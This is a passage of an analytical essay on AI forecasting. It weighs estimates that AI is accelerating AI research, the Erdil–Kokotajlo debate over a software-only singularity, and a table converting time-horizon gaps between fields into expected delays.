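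If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it and on the efficiency of the training methods. Their growth rates add up. If computing grows at rate c and efficiency at rate e, doubling the total while c stays the same means that efficiency has to grow at 2e + c. That is 2 + c/e times its old rate, or 2.5 to 3 times if c is between half of e and all of it.
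2. Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which also take computing. If labour and computing matter equally, the speed of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing). With the same computing, going two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still. Cotra settles on about ten times.

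Anthropic's staff informally report a similar factor, about 12. Both figures are rough, and the second step in particular depends on an assumption about labour and computing that nobody has measured well.

Even so, a factor near ten would be remarkable for models that cannot yet do the most important parts of the job alone. Supervision seems to make up for a lot of unreliability, at least when the supervisors know the work well enough to spot the mistakes.

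Anthropic's speedup may just be large-scale reinforcement learning arriving late. In November 2026, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running post on LessWrong, that OpenAI's models had a very similar speedup in 2024. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by about the same factor.

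METR's own figures are consistent with a single jump from a new training method. The speedup is only 1.4 times when the index includes every developer, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Its view that AI now explains most of the speedup rests on the redacted evidence, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The difference matters a great deal for forecasting because a speedup caused by AI should grow as the AI improves, while a single jump gives no reason to expect another.

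On either reading, the finding covers the kind of work models were already best at. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant but notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's assessment therefore supports Patel's claim that AI research is speeding up, but it provides very little support for the claim that broader capabilities will soon follow.

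### Erdil's slower forecast

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*. Erdil accepts that AI is speeding up research but doubts how far this will go. His median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over what Erdil calls a software-only singularity. In that scenario, computing power and the supply of data not generated by AI stay fixed, but AI keeps finding better ways to use them. Each improvement helps it find the next, until ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. After that, he expects weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do to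 disappear fairly quickly.

The rules in the table will matter for many years if Erdil is right about computing and data, because each kind of work will need its own data and practice. But if Kokotajlo is right, most of the capabilities in the "late" cells might arrive only a year or two after those in the "early" ones, and a forecaster would learn little from the order.

Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and robots will be able to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Both predictions are good tests, although people could disagree about what counts as meeting them.

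Games keep score, so by the checking rule models should learn them easily once a developer decides to train on them. But many games also require the sustained looking that models were so bad at in July 2026, and some take dozens of hours, during which the player has to remember what happened. A model that beats a game after long practice on it would not surprise Karpathy, but one that does so the day the game comes out, in about the time a person needs, would have closed much of the gap in learning that Sutskever describes.

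If robots first do laundry at human speed in 2027, that would be about five years later than the median forecast made in 2016. It would also be a reason not to rely too heavily on Moravec's paradox, since a skill that depends on abilities that evolved long ago would have arrived only a year or so after AI began to prove famous theorems. Erdil forecasts laundry in 2027 but full automation only in 2040, which implies that folding clothes is a small part of housework.

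### What time horizons in different fields allow a forecaster to infer

METR has also measured time horizons outside software. In other fields it found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels.

If two fields really do grow at the same rate, a forecaster can turn the gap between them into a delay. Suppose the horizon in one field is R times as long as in another, and both double every d months. The weaker field will reach the stronger field's present level after

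d × log₂(R)

months. The growth rate itself is uncertain. The table uses METR's two estimates of the doubling time, seven months and 131 days, and a third of about three and a half months from *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the trend for recent models.

| Gap between the fields | Doublings | Delay at 7 months each | Delay at 131 days each | Delay at 3.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 year |
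| 100 times | 6.6 | 3.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 5.8 years | 3.6 years | 2.9 years |

A large gap can therefore close in a few years. Naam's two estimates of the gap between METR's benchmark and real work at OpenAI were 33 times and 133 times. If performance on real work improves at the benchmark's rate, doubling every 131 days, it is about 1.8 to 2.5 years behind.

The forecast depends on the trends staying parallel, and they may not for work that requires knowing a particular client, because METR's tasks in every field are ones that a newcomer could do from written instructions. The formula also does not work where models have not begun to succeed, as with METR's request for new tests of AI, because there is no horizon to compare. The measurements are also getting worse at the top end. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the abilities most relevant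 to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

The gap between fields is still one of the most useful things to watch, because Patel's argument and the checking explanation imply different futures for it. Suppose a checkable field has a horizon 100 times as long as a less checkable field's, and both horizons double every 131 days. If automated research makes both fields improve twice as fast, the gap stays at 100 times and the second field's lag falls from 2.4 years to 1.2. If only the checkable field speeds up, the gap grows to almost 700 times within a year. METR's assessment of Anthropic doesn't show which is happening, because it measured only well-specified tasks.
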